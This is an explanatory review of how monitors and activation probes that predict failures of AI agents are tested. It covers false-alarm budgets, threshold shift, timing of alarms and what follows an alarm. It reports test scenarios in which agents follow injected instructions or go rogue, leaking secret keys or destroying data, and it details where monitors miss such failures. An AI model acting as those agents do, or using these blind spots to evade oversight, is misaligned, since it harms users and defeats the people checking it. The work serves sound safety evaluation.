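Agents built on language models leave detailed records of their instructions, their actions and how each task ended. A tester can run a catastrophe predictor over these records, compare its scores with the known outcomes and draw an ROC curve without running the agent again. Papers on language models usually call such a predictor a monitor. This method takes few resources, harms nobody and lets several predictors score the same runs. However, it measures only detection, because nobody responds to the alarms.

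Operators work under a limit on false alarms, so some recent tests report the share of catastrophes caught within such a limit. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of alarms in industrial plants, gives the example of a predictor that decides every 30 seconds. It makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false positive rate of 1 per cent means about 29 false alarms a day. The study takes its sensitivity figures from the last corner of the ROC staircase within the limit, because no single threshold reaches the points between corners. With 75 safe cases and a limit of 5 per cent, that corner has at most three false alarms, since a fourth would raise the rate to 5.3 per cent.

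Sensitivity read off the test's own ROC curve still tends to be too high, because the tester picks the threshold after seeing the outcomes. In a stricter test, the tester sets the threshold on one group of records and counts catches and false alarms on another.

### What an activation probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A text monitor takes the text as input instead, and is often a second language model instructed to judge how dangerous the text is.

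The probe's main advantage is that it needs little extra computation, because the model already computes the activations to write its answer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that their probes need about a million times less computation than text monitors of similar accuracy.

In principle, activations contain no information beyond what is in the text. Gao points out that a model computes them from its input text, so anyone with the same text and enough computing power could reproduce them. A text monitor of limited size may still fail to work out something that the larger model has already worked out. A probe that does better than a text monitor given the same text has therefore made better use of the available data and computation, but it has not necessarily uncovered a hidden intention.

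### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's answer could lead to significant harm, as when a user asks for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on synthetic examples and tested them on six other datasets, most of them written by people. They had the language model GPT-4o label each test example as high-stakes or low-stakes, then discarded examples with ambiguous labels and kept equal numbers of the two kinds.

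The probes had an average AUC above 0.91 on these datasets. But at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught only 43 per cent of the high-stakes conversations, and the best text monitor caught 55 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the text monitors could work alone where a false positive directly affects a user. They suggest using a probe as a first filter that passes suspicious conversations to a monitor that uses more computation. A false positive rate of 20 to 40 per cent may then be acceptable, because a false alarm leads only to extra computation.

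Real traffic would probably be harder to classify, because it includes the ambiguous cases that the researchers removed. Single words could also cause errors. The probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not when the researchers deleted "emergency".

### Gao's audit of four settings

Gao used this benchmark as one of four settings in an audit of whether good probes make good alarms. In the second, the goal was to predict whether a model would refuse a request before the model began its response. A refusal is a future event with a clear outcome, though it is not a catastrophe. The other two settings involved agents. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads, and the goal was to predict whether the agent would carry them out. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent works in a web application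 for managing customers, and the goal was to predict which tasks would fail.

In each setting, Gao compared a text monitor, an activation probe and a combination of the two. Gao used separate safe cases to set thresholds that would, with 95 per cent confidence, keep the false-alarm rate within a limit of 5 or 10 per cent. Gao aimed to catch at least 80 per cent of the positive cases.

| Setting and predictor | AUC | Caught at 5% budget | Caught at 10% budget | Actual false alarms at 5% and 10% |
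|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations, combined | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 0.7%, 2.3% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 2.4%, 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, probe on last token | 0.803 | 5% | 53% | 0%, 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, probe on average of all tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 11% | 0%, 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, probe on activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | none |

No predictor reached the target, but the reasons differed. For refusals at the 5 per cent budget, the main problem was that too many safe cases scored as high as refusals did. The 372 safe cases were plenty for choosing the threshold, and even a threshold without the margin for statistical confidence would have caught only 75 per cent of refusals. At the 10 per cent budget, dropping the margin would have raised detection to 81 per cent, but with false alarms at 11.4 per cent, over the budget.

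Scores also overlapped in the high-stakes setting, and scarce data probably made the result worse. With only 69 safe cases available, the threshold for the 5 per cent false-alarm limit had to be the highest safe score. That threshold produced false alarms on 0.7 per cent of the test cases, well below the limit.

Adding activations to the text monitor still raised detection there from 38 to 64 per cent at the 5 per cent false-alarm limit, but it raised the AUC only from 0.940 to 0.957. Comparing the AUCs alone would have given little reason to prefer the combined predictor.

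### Shift and scarcity in the agent settings

The AgentDojo test had 82 cases, each an attack that the agent faced in up to ten separate attempts. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt raised an alarm, and as a catch if any unsafe attempt did. Seventy-five cases had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

The thresholds were meant to give a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, but the rate was 18.7 per cent (14 of 75 cases) for the last-token probe and 20 per cent for both the text monitor and the combination. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probe would have had less than a 0.2 per cent chance of raising at least 14 false alarms. Gao therefore attributes the excess to a shift between the two sets, which contained different user tasks.

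The probe that averaged activations over all tokens had an AUC of 0.922, but at the 5 per cent setting it raised no alarms and so caught none of the 38 unsafe cases. A predictor can have an AUC as high as 0.95 and still catch nothing at a false positive rate of 5 per cent if the highest-scoring 5 per cent of safe cases outscore every unsafe one. The two results also use different alarm units, because the AUC compares single attempts, whereas the threshold had to allow for the highest score among all the safe attempts at a case.

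At the 5 per cent setting, the text monitor caught 2 of 38 unsafe cases when each case had ten attempts, but 5 of 14 when Gao kept only the first attempt and recalculated the thresholds. The monitor's two false alarms at that setting both came from tasks in a simulated Slack workplace, where it raised false alarms on 14 per cent of the cases with a safe attempt, compared with 2.7 per cent overall.

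In ST-WebAgentBench, the 23 independent safe cases mentioned earlier were too few for either budget, although the test runs supplied 2,237 scored moments. More safe cases would solve this problem, but they would not solve the overlap or the shift in the other settings.

Gao is cautious about how far the audit generalises. Both agent tests studied one layer of one small model. AgentDojo used a single kind of attack and had 38 unsafe cases, below the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. Gao had seen earlier results for the other two benchmarks before analysing them. The four settings were not a random sample, so they cannot show how often probes fail as alarms. Gao also did not measure the burden of reviewing or blocking.

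### A medical predictor at three limits

Detection can fall steeply as the limit on false alarms tightens. *SingProbe Technical Report* (Sing Team, Ant Group, 2026) describes a probe that reads a model's activations while the model generates text. Its medical version, SingProbe-Med, is designed to detect harmful advice, such as a wrong dose. An alarm temporarily changes how the model selects its next words, rather than calling a human. The developers fixed the thresholds on separate data before the test. SingProbe-Med had an AUC of 0.853 in the test.

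The last column of the table shows what precision would be if one response in 1,000 were harmful and the actual false positive rate equaled the limit.

| Allowed false positive rate | Harmful responses caught | Precision in the test | Precision at one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.7% | 92.3% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 32.4% | 93.9% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 12.0% | 96.8% | 1.2% |

The test precision is high because harmful responses outnumbered safe ones by more than two to one. The detection rates are lower than the AUC of 0.853 might suggest. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, that AUC would correspond to catching 58, 44 and 20 per cent of harmful responses at the three false-alarm limits.

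The general version of SingProbe had a false positive rate of about 0.01 per cent on responses to five collections of ordinary questions, including school mathematics and programming exercises. These are easy safe cases, like the rest periods in tests of fall detectors, so the rate is weak evidence of how often a predictor would raise alarms on correct medical advice about a dangerous drug.

### Thresholds on new data

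Tests of other predictors have shown shifts similar to the one in AgentDojo. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. They set thresholds for 5 per cent false alarms on 200 curated harmless instructions, then applied them to messages from real users. One detector's false-alarm rate rose to about 12 to 27 per cent, depending on the model it monitored. An operator who had hired reviewers for the 5 per cent rate would have had two to five times as many false alarms as planned.

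Setting the threshold on real users' messages gave better control of false alarms, but this works only if the predictor still reliably ranks dangerous cases above safe ones. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), five probes had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on data resembling their training examples, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 matched pairs of harmless and harmful prompts. At the old thresholds, the probes would have blocked 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless prompts. With new thresholds chosen from matched pairs, the cross-validated error was still 0.23 to 0.33.

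A tester who measures AUC on the new data will notice if the predictor ranks cases less well, but can miss a shift in its scores. If all scores rise by the same amount, AUC stays the same while false alarms at the old threshold increase. A predictor that can no longer rank the cases needs retraining, which may not take much data. McKenzie and colleagues significantly improved their probes by adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting.

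### Difficult tasks and failing runs

A predictor can also achieve a high AUC by recognising difficult tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each. The agent solves the easy task nine times and the hard task once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the easy task a score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a score of 0.9.

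Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful runs gives 100 pairs. A correctly ordered pair counts as one and a tie as a half.

| Failed run | Successful run | Number of pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

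The contributions add up to 90, so the AUC is 0.90. But within each task all scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the predictor would call a human to all ten attempts at the hard task, including the successful one, and would miss the failed attempt at the easy task. The human would learn only that the task is hard, which was known before the run.

The pooled AUC, calculated over all runs together, is a weighted average:

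pooled AUC = w × (within-task AUC) + (1 − w) × (between-task AUC),

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. In the example, w is 0.18 and the between-task AUC is 81/82. The weight shrinks rapidly as a benchmark adds tasks. In a dataset with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that w was only about 0.07 per cent. If the between-task comparisons did not change, raising the within-task AUC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would add about 0.0003 to the pooled figure.

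The researchers then tested predictors on large collections of repeated runs. The table gives results for about 80,000 attempts at programming tasks by three Llama models. "Within-task" here means the same task and the same model.

| What the predictor knew | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
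| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only how often that model fails that task | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The later rows cover fewer runs because many had already ended, but the within-task AUC also rose in a fixed group of runs followed from the first turn to the tenth. In a second collection, from a stronger model, the within-task AUC stayed at about 0.50 through 20 turns, while the pooled AUC was about 0.66. In a third collection, which covered 17 models, failures were generally harder to predict for more capable agents.

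Activation probes did no better early in a run. Their within-task AUC averaged about 0.51 for each of two models. For one of these models, a baseline that used only the run's length so far had a higher pooled AUC than the best probe, although it was also near chance within tasks. That test was large enough to rule out a within-task AUC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal.

Testing on stored runs can also use information that would not be available during a live run. One published method makes its prediction a quarter of the way through a run, but that point can't be identified live because the run's total length is not yet known. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reconstructed the method and measured an AUC of 0.63 at the quarter mark. When they instead stopped each run after a fixed number of turns, with about as much of the run available, the AUC fell to 0.57.

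### Separating the run from the model

Even when runs are compared within a task, a predictor can still score better by recognising which model is at work. Shi and Assunção (2026) examine this problem in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, using 3,492 runs in which seven models each tried to fix the same 500 software problems once. They measured each problem's difficulty without looking at these runs, by counting how many of 16 other models had failed it. The table covers the runs still going after 20 steps. Its last two columns divide the comparisons within a problem by whether the model that failed was weaker or stronger overall than the one that succeeded.

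| Score | Pooled AUC | Same problem | Weaker model failed | Stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the problem | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overall failure rate of the model | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Text of the run so far | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The predictor that used the run's text had an AUC of 0.61 within problems. But it did worse than chance when the stronger model was the one that failed, so it was largely detecting weak models from their text. Adding its score to difficulty and model identity changed the pooled AUC by −0.001, and the change was statistically equivalent to zero in all 18 versions that Shi and Assunção tried.

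Their predictors were simple. Each model attempted each problem only once, so the main data could not show whether it would have succeeded on another try. The failures in both studies were mostly unsolved programming tasks rather than catastrophes. An agent about to delete a database may leave clearer evidence in its record than one that has misunderstood a bug, but neither study tests this.

The same check would be difficult for catastrophes because it needs tasks with both safe and catastrophic runs. In the two largest coding collections, only 22 to 28 per cent of the repeated task and model combinations had both outcomes, even though at least half of the runs failed. Gao's AgentDojo test had 31 cases with both outcomes. Its AUC of 0.922 comes from comparing attempts across many different cases, so part of it may reflect which attacks usually work rather than which attempts were about to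 go wrong.

Recognising dangerous tasks is still useful for deciding which tasks a human should supervise from the start. The high-stakes probe does this by design, flagging conversations where harm is possible. But an alarm that interrupts a particular run needs evidence from that run, and its value also depends on what the interruption achieves.

### Comparing designs by AUC

Researchers can use AUC to compare designs before anyone has set a false-alarm budget. McKenzie and colleagues used it to compare six ways of combining per-token scores into one score for a conversation. Using only the last token's score consistently did badly, while averages and learned weights over all tokens did well.

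AUC also uses the data efficiently. Suppose a test has 300 catastrophes and 300 safe cases, with scores that follow two bell curves of equal width and an AUC of 0.91. The standard error of the AUC is about 0.012. Sensitivity at a false positive rate of 1 per cent is about 33 per cent, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points because the threshold depends on roughly three safe cases. A better design with an AUC of 0.93 would have a sensitivity of about 41 per cent. The improvement is about 1.6 standard errors in AUC but only 0.9 in sensitivity, so AUC is more likely to detect it.

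This advantage holds only if the better design is better across the whole curve. Gao trained one refusal probe to perform well only at false positive rates up to 10 per cent. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, so choosing by AUC would have meant rejecting it, but at the 10 per cent limit it caught 81 per cent of refusals instead of 78 per cent, with fewer false alarms. Gao treats the result as exploratory because the test results were already known. A similar probe trained for the 5 per cent limit caught only 57 per cent of refusals, down from 72 per cent.

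## Whether the alarm comes before the failure

An AUC over recorded runs does not show whether the alarms came before or after the failures began. To find out, a tester has to mark when each failure began.

### Three tasks with one AUC

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) distinguishes three tasks for a predictor that monitors a language model as it writes. Response classification judges a finished response. Failure detection raises an alarm while the failure is under way. Early warning raises an alarm before the failure starts, the only time an intervention can prevent all of it.

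Suppose a run of 1,000 steps starts to fail at step 600. Three predictors each give one step a score of 0.9 and all the others 0.2. The high score comes at step 550 for predictor A, step 620 for predictor B and step 1,000 for predictor C. In safe runs, none of them gives a score above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8, A warns 50 steps before the failure starts, B detects it 20 steps after it starts, and C raises its alarm at the last step of the run.

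If the tester scores each run by its highest step, all three predictors give the failing run 0.9 and no safe run more than 0.5, so all three have an AUC of 1. The maximum doesn't show when the score peaked. Scoring every step separately doesn't solve the problem if the tester labels all the steps after the onset as positive, because a predictor can then get a high AUC by recognising failures that are already visible. A sepsis score has a similar weakness if it reacts to signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

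### Scoring alarms against the onset

De Negri and colleagues propose a protocol named PREWARN. Someone first marks where each failure begins. The tester then sets a limit on the share of safe responses that may raise any alarm, and uses validation responses to find the lowest threshold that stays within that limit. Without changing the threshold, the tester runs the predictor on separate test responses. The first alarm is the first token that scores at or above the threshold, and the tester compares its position with the start of the failure. Where misses do more harm than false alarms, the tester can set the threshold by a limit on misses instead.

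The protocol's main measures are:

- The detection rate is the share of failing responses that raise an alarm at any time.
- The early-warning rate is the share of those detected failures whose first alarm comes before the onset.
- Warning coverage is the share of tokens at or above the threshold among the 256 tokens before each onset, pooled over all failing responses.
- The median lead is the median distance in tokens between the first alarm and the onset, again among detected failures only.

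A predictor that detects 10 of 100 failures, nine of them before the onset, has an early-warning rate of 90 per cent but gives early warning of only 9 per cent of all failures. Multiplying the early-warning rate by the detection rate gives this second figure. Warning coverage can also mislead, because a predictor that flags tokens everywhere will flag many of the last 256. De Negri and colleagues therefore compare warning coverage with the share of tokens flagged before that window.

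Some alarms come before the failure by luck. To measure how many, the protocol includes a random alarm that flags each token with the same small probability q, chosen to match the predictor's false-alarm budget. If safe responses are 500 tokens long and the budget is 5 per cent, then 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q is about one in 10,000. The random alarm then goes off in 34 per cent of failing responses that are 4,096 tokens long. If the onset lies a quarter of the way through, about 29 per cent of its first alarms come before the onset. A real predictor's share has to be higher than this to show that it detects failures in advance.

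### Repetition loops in three language models

De Negri and colleagues tested the protocol on repetition loops, in which a language model repeats a passage until it reaches its length limit, here 4,096 tokens. They collected responses from Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts. In the main test set, 3 per cent of Apertus's responses, 8 per cent of Llama's and 9 per cent of Mistral's ended in a loop. Another language model marked the first token of each loop as the onset, and people checked its labels in the test sets.

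The language model had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late in ten of Apertus's 139 loops, which made some alarms raised after the onset look like warnings. Correcting the labels lowered Apertus's warning coverage by up to 5 percentage points in the main test and up to 12 points on prompts from new sources.

Nearly every predictor had an almost perfect AUC, including a rule that uses only the length of the response. The rule gives a score of 1 to the last token of a response that reaches the length limit, and 0 to every other token. Its AUC was about 0.999 on all three models, but it never raised an alarm before a loop began. On Apertus, its median alarm came 3,276 tokens after the onset. Even random scores had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.90, because looping responses are longer. For example, the highest of 4,096 random scores exceeds the highest of 500 with probability 4,096/4,596, or 0.89.

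The researchers also altered the scores of real probes while keeping the highest score in each response, which left the AUC unchanged. In one version they shuffled the scores within each response, and in another they set every score except the highest to the minimum. At a false-alarm budget of 1 per cent, the early-warning rate was 95 to 96 per cent with shuffled scores and 1 to 2 per cent with all but the highest score set to the minimum. Neither version could run live, since shuffling, for example, moves scores from the end of a response to the beginning, but the experiment shows how little the AUC restricts when the alarm comes.

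Unaltered probes showed the same gap. On Apertus, the AUC stayed above 0.96 at every layer the probe read, but warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. Choosing a probe by its AUC would have meant missing some warnings. The two training methods with the highest AUC gave early-warning rates of 55 and 58 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the method the researchers chose for its warning coverage.

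The table shows the share of all loops for which the chosen probe raised an alarm before onset, with the share for random alarms in brackets. Each share is the detection rate multiplied by the early-warning rate.

| False-alarm budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% (2%) | 18% (2%) | 7% (1%) |
| 5% | 66% (8%) | 59% (10%) | 26% (6%) |
| 10% | 75% (16%) | 72% (19%) | 38% (12%) |

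At the 5 per cent budget, the median first alarm came 172 tokens before the onset of the loop on Apertus and 137 before it on Llama, but 108 tokens after it on Mistral. The Mistral probe flagged 3 per cent of the last 256 tokens before the onset and 5 per cent of earlier ones, so its score did not rise as the loop approached. De Negri and colleagues suggest that on Mistral the signal may be weak or absent until the loop begins. Six untrained rules, based on response length, repeated text or the model's confidence in its output, gave warnings at most slightly more often than random alarms on any of the models.

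Even the Apertus result would mean many false alarms. Of 1,000 responses, about 32 would loop, and the probe would flag 21 of them in time. It would also flag about 54 safe responses, so only about a quarter of its alarms would be timely warnings of a real loop.

The researchers also trained probes together with small changes to a copy of the model, which requires extra computation. On Apertus, this raised warning coverage from 19 to 52 per cent, but the early-warning rate only from 66 to 70 per cent. Most of the newly flagged tokens were in responses that already had an early alarm, so a person responding to the first alarm would have gained little.

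On prompts from new sources, the simpler probes raised false alarms on 0.3 per cent of safe responses, far below the 5 per cent allowed. Their early-warning rate fell to 46 per cent on Apertus, 20 per cent on Llama and 12 per cent on Mistral. An operator could have let the false-alarm rate rise to the 5 per cent limit by resetting the threshold on safe responses from those sources.

### Loops as a stand-in for catastrophes

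Loops suit this kind of test because hundreds occur naturally and people can locate the onset fairly precisely. But they differ from catastrophes in ways that affect the results. Stopping a loop late wastes only computing time. A looping response always runs to the length limit, whereas an agent can delete a database in a short run. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a safe response would have ended, so the probes may partly be detecting length. A loop also develops within the model's own text, while an agent's catastrophe may depend on what a website returns next, which cannot be predicted from the model's activations.

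Evidence from one kind of failure can disprove the assumption that a high AUC implies early warning, but it can't predict how often a probe would warn of a different failure, especially as the early-warning rate varied so much between three models of similar size. De Negri and colleagues chose their training method using only loops, and they did not test whether stopping or redirecting a response after an alarm helps.

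### Prompt alarms on rogue coding agents

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) examines failures closer to a catastrophe, in which coding agents go rogue, for example by sending secret keys to an outside address or destroying data. Language models wrote the runs from 127 incident patterns and were told at which step the violation should begin. The main test used 108 rogue runs and 108 matching clean ones. The predictors checked each proposed action before it would be carried out, and only the first alarm in a run counted.

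The early intervention rate in StepShield is the share of detected rogue runs in which the first alarm comes at the onset of the rogue behavior or up to three steps later. An alarm before the onset does not count toward the rate. The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the onset to the first alarm, and is negative when the first alarm comes before the onset on average.

| Predictor | Rogue runs detected | False positive rate | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap |
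|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 23% | −5.0 |
| 23 types of behavioural rule | 24% | 25% | 8% | −5.3 |
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 6% | 89% | −0.4 |
| Text patterns, then language model | 76% | 44% | 40% | −2.7 |

An alarm at a random step would have had an early intervention rate of 24 per cent, so the timing of the text-pattern alarms was no better than chance. Multiplying the early intervention rate by the detection rate gives the share of all rogue runs with an early alarm, which was 85 per cent for the language model and 20 per cent for the text patterns.

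The results depend heavily on the test runs. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the language model had an early intervention rate of 59 per cent and a false positive rate of 36 per cent. The text patterns had a false positive rate of 19 per cent, reversing the ranking of the two predictors. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because the larger one shares its templates with the runs used to develop the patterns. Language models wrote all the runs to a specification, so neither set shows how promptly the alarms would come with real agents.

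### The same alarms under two rules

PREWARN and StepShield both report how often alarms are early, but they measure this differently. Suppose a predictor monitors ten runs that fail. It raises no alarm in one, and the table shows when its first alarms occur in the other nine.

| First alarm | Runs | Early under PREWARN | Early under StepShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 8, 2 and 1 steps before the onset | 4 | Yes | No |
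| At the onset, and 1 and 2 steps after it | 3 | No | Yes |
| 5 and 9 steps after the onset | 2 | No | No |

PREWARN's rule gives 44 per cent (4/9) and StepShield's gives 33 per cent (3/9). No alarm counts under both rules. A predictor that always raised its alarm one step before the onset would score 100 per cent under PREWARN's rule and zero under StepShield's, and one that always raised it at the onset would score the reverse. The intervention gap in the example is about −0.7 steps (−6/9), which makes the alarms look prompt only because those that are much too late cancel out those that are very early.

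Part of the difference is that StepShield's predictors receive an action before it happens, so an alarm at the onset can block the first harmful step, whereas in PREWARN the model has already produced the first token of the failure by then. But StepShield also gives full credit to an alarm three steps after the onset, which is too late if the first rogue step deletes the data. On the larger set, the language model's early intervention rate was 34 per cent when the window ended one step after the onset and 91 per cent when it ended ten steps after.

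Other researchers use different cutoffs. According to De Negri and colleagues, Itkin's study of invented facts counts an alarm before the onset as a miss, while Kavumba and colleagues accept any alarm up to the end of the first unsafe sentence. In the early AUC for robots, an alarm counted if it came at or before the onset. Two published rates of "early" alarms are therefore comparable only if they use the same rule. A tester who knows the last step at which someone could prevent the harm can instead subtract the time that person needs to respond and count only alarms before the resulting cutoff.

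### Foresight or false alarm

That rule still credits an alarm at the very start of a run. Such an alarm may reflect a real sign of trouble, or it may come from a predictor that raises alarms on almost anything.

StepShield gives no credit for alarms raised before a violation, which suits its data. It placed each violation at a randomly chosen step and had the model write harmless steps until then, so those earlier steps should contain little evidence of what was coming. When a failure develops naturally, its cause may build up over many steps, and this rule would penalise the most useful warnings.

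One way to check whether early alarms predict the failure is to compare failing runs with safe runs at the same step. If a predictor raises alarms as often at step 5 of safe runs as at step 5 of runs that fail at step 17, those early alarms do not help predict the failure. StepShield's text patterns raised alarms on 86 per cent of rogue runs and 78 per cent of clean ones, so most of their premature alarms in rogue runs were probably ordinary false alarms.

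De Negri and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the probes with extra training. On Apertus, these probes flagged a larger share of tokens more than 1,000 tokens before a loop than at any point in the first 2,048 tokens of safe responses, which suggests that they can predict loops in advance. On Llama, the share flagged in safe responses reached the same level once the responses were long enough, so the early flags may partly reflect response length.

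An early alarm can also be correct because the task is difficult, without giving any information about the particular run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether predictors can foresee failures in language model training, using 300 runs, 100 of which failed. Excluding a predictor that used part of the definition of failure, the best one caught 41 per cent of the failures at a fixed false-alarm rate, with a median lead of 60 per cent of the run's budget. In a sample of 90 alarms, predictors cited the run's configuration as a reason for 77 per cent of the false alarms and 50 per cent of the correct early ones. They cited the shape of the training curve more often for the correct alarms. The configuration is known before the run starts, so an alarm based on it resembles one based only on the task's difficulty.

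### How the window changes the ROC curve

When a tester scores individual steps, the prediction window determines which early alarms count as correct. For example, a test might include 100 runs that fail after 20 steps and 100 safe runs of 20 steps. At one threshold, the predictor flags 60 per cent of the last two steps before each failure, 20 per cent of the eight steps before those, and 2 per cent of all other steps. It flags 340 steps in total.

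| Prediction window | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 120/200 = 60% | 220/3,800 = 5.8% | 120/340 = 35% |
| 10 steps | 280/1,000 = 28% | 60/3,000 = 2.0% | 280/340 = 82% |

The longer window turns 160 false alarms into correct ones, which raises precision and lowers the false positive rate. It also adds 640 unflagged steps to the positives, so the true positive rate falls by more than half. The operating point moves down and to the left even though the predictor has not changed. The CoinRun curves for different prediction windows therefore measured partly different things. *PrefixGuard* (2026) reports that training predictors of agent failures with a longer horizon consistently gave more lead time but did not always catch more failures.

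StepShield's rule gives no credit for premature alarms, so the ROC curve can fall as the false positive rate rises. Lowering the threshold never removes an alarm, but it can move a run's first alarm from just after the onset to long before it, and the run then stops counting as a success. If the threshold is so low that every run raises an alarm at its first step, the false positive rate is 100 per cent and the early intervention rate is zero, because no run in StepShield goes wrong at the first step. Under PREWARN's rule, the same threshold gives an early-warning rate of 100 per cent, so that rate means little unless the false-alarm budget is reported with it.

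### Confidence that becomes informative at the end

A predictor can also fail to warn because its signal is only weakly related to the outcome until late in the run. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five language models attempt each of 646 difficult research questions eight times, searching the web for most of them. At every step, the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100. A run failed if its final answer was wrong. For runs of at least 11 steps, the researchers calculated the AUC at each tenth of the run, using only the information available by then.

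Confidence at the last step had an average AUC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, confidence and four measures based on the probabilities of the model's words all had average AUCs of 0.60 or less, and at 90 per cent of the run all were still below 0.70. Combining the measures did not help. An alarm triggered by confidence below 80 at the halfway point would have caught 62 per cent of failures with a precision of 68 per cent. About 62 per cent of all runs failed, so an alarm would have raised a supervisor's estimate of the chance of failure by only about six percentage points.

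Li and colleagues attribute this to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. Confidence in an abandoned search has little bearing on the final answer. On one benchmark, 87 per cent of runs contained at least one detected switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. To check whether difficult questions were causing both the switching and the poor predictions, the researchers divided one model's runs by difficulty. In every group, confidence predicted the outcome much better five steps after the last switch than one step before it. For hard questions, the AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.74.

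In the main experiment, the researchers asked the models how likely the next step was to find useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. They also tried two versions about the final answer on one model and found the same pattern. A live alarm could not identify the halfway point of a run.

Early prediction was better on tasks where actions have lasting effects. On command-line programming tasks, the halfway AUC of stated confidence was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models, and switching was less common. Early prediction was also better when a second language model looked for signs such as repeated failed searches. Its halfway AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence in the same runs. By the end, confidence had the higher AUC, at 0.93 compared with 0.81.

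For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the agent's final answer and starting again if confidence is low. For a similar number of steps, this produced more correct answers than making the agent pause and reflect during the run. Restarting works here because a wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it, whereas an agent that has deleted a database cannot undo the damage by starting again.

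## Experiments on what follows an alarm

An ROC curve scores predictions, but the operator wants fewer catastrophes. An alarm prevents one only if somebody or something responds correctly and the response works. The share of catastrophes prevented is therefore

prevention = sensitivity × chance of a correct response × chance that the response works.

The second factor covers only catastrophes that raised an alarm, and the third only those that also received a correct response.

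Suppose a predictor raises alarms on 90 of 100 catastrophes. Reviewers stop the agent in 70 per cent of those cases, or 63, and the stop comes in time in 80 per cent of the 63, so about 50 catastrophes are prevented. The ROC curve includes only the first of these three rates, the share of catastrophes that trigger an alarm. A better predictor that caught 99 catastrophes would raise the number prevented to about 55, whereas keeping the old predictor and getting reviewers to stop the agent in 90 per cent of cases would raise it to about 65.

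The product also leaves out the harm that an alarm can do when nothing was wrong.

### An accurate critic that made agents worse

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested a failure predictor that could interrupt agents built on language models. The predictor, called a critic, was a small language model trained on steps from recorded runs, each labelled with whether the run eventually succeeded. Its AUC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. That figure comes from 1,372 samples but only 21 tasks, and because it pools tasks, it may partly reflect differences in difficulty between them.

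The critic raised an alarm when its estimated probability of failure exceeded 0.6. In one version, the program undid the agent's latest action and let it try again (rollback). In the other, the action went ahead and the agent received a message warning that the run might fail (append). Neither version involved a human. The researchers tested both versions with the critic's original probabilities and with probabilities adjusted to match observed frequencies.

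The experiments tested three agents on HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents; GAIA, which sets tasks for a general assistant; and ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Benchmark and agent | Without critic | With critic, worst to best variant |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7 to 54.7 |
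| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 to 70.3 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7 to 38.5 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9 to 14.5 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 to 31.1 |
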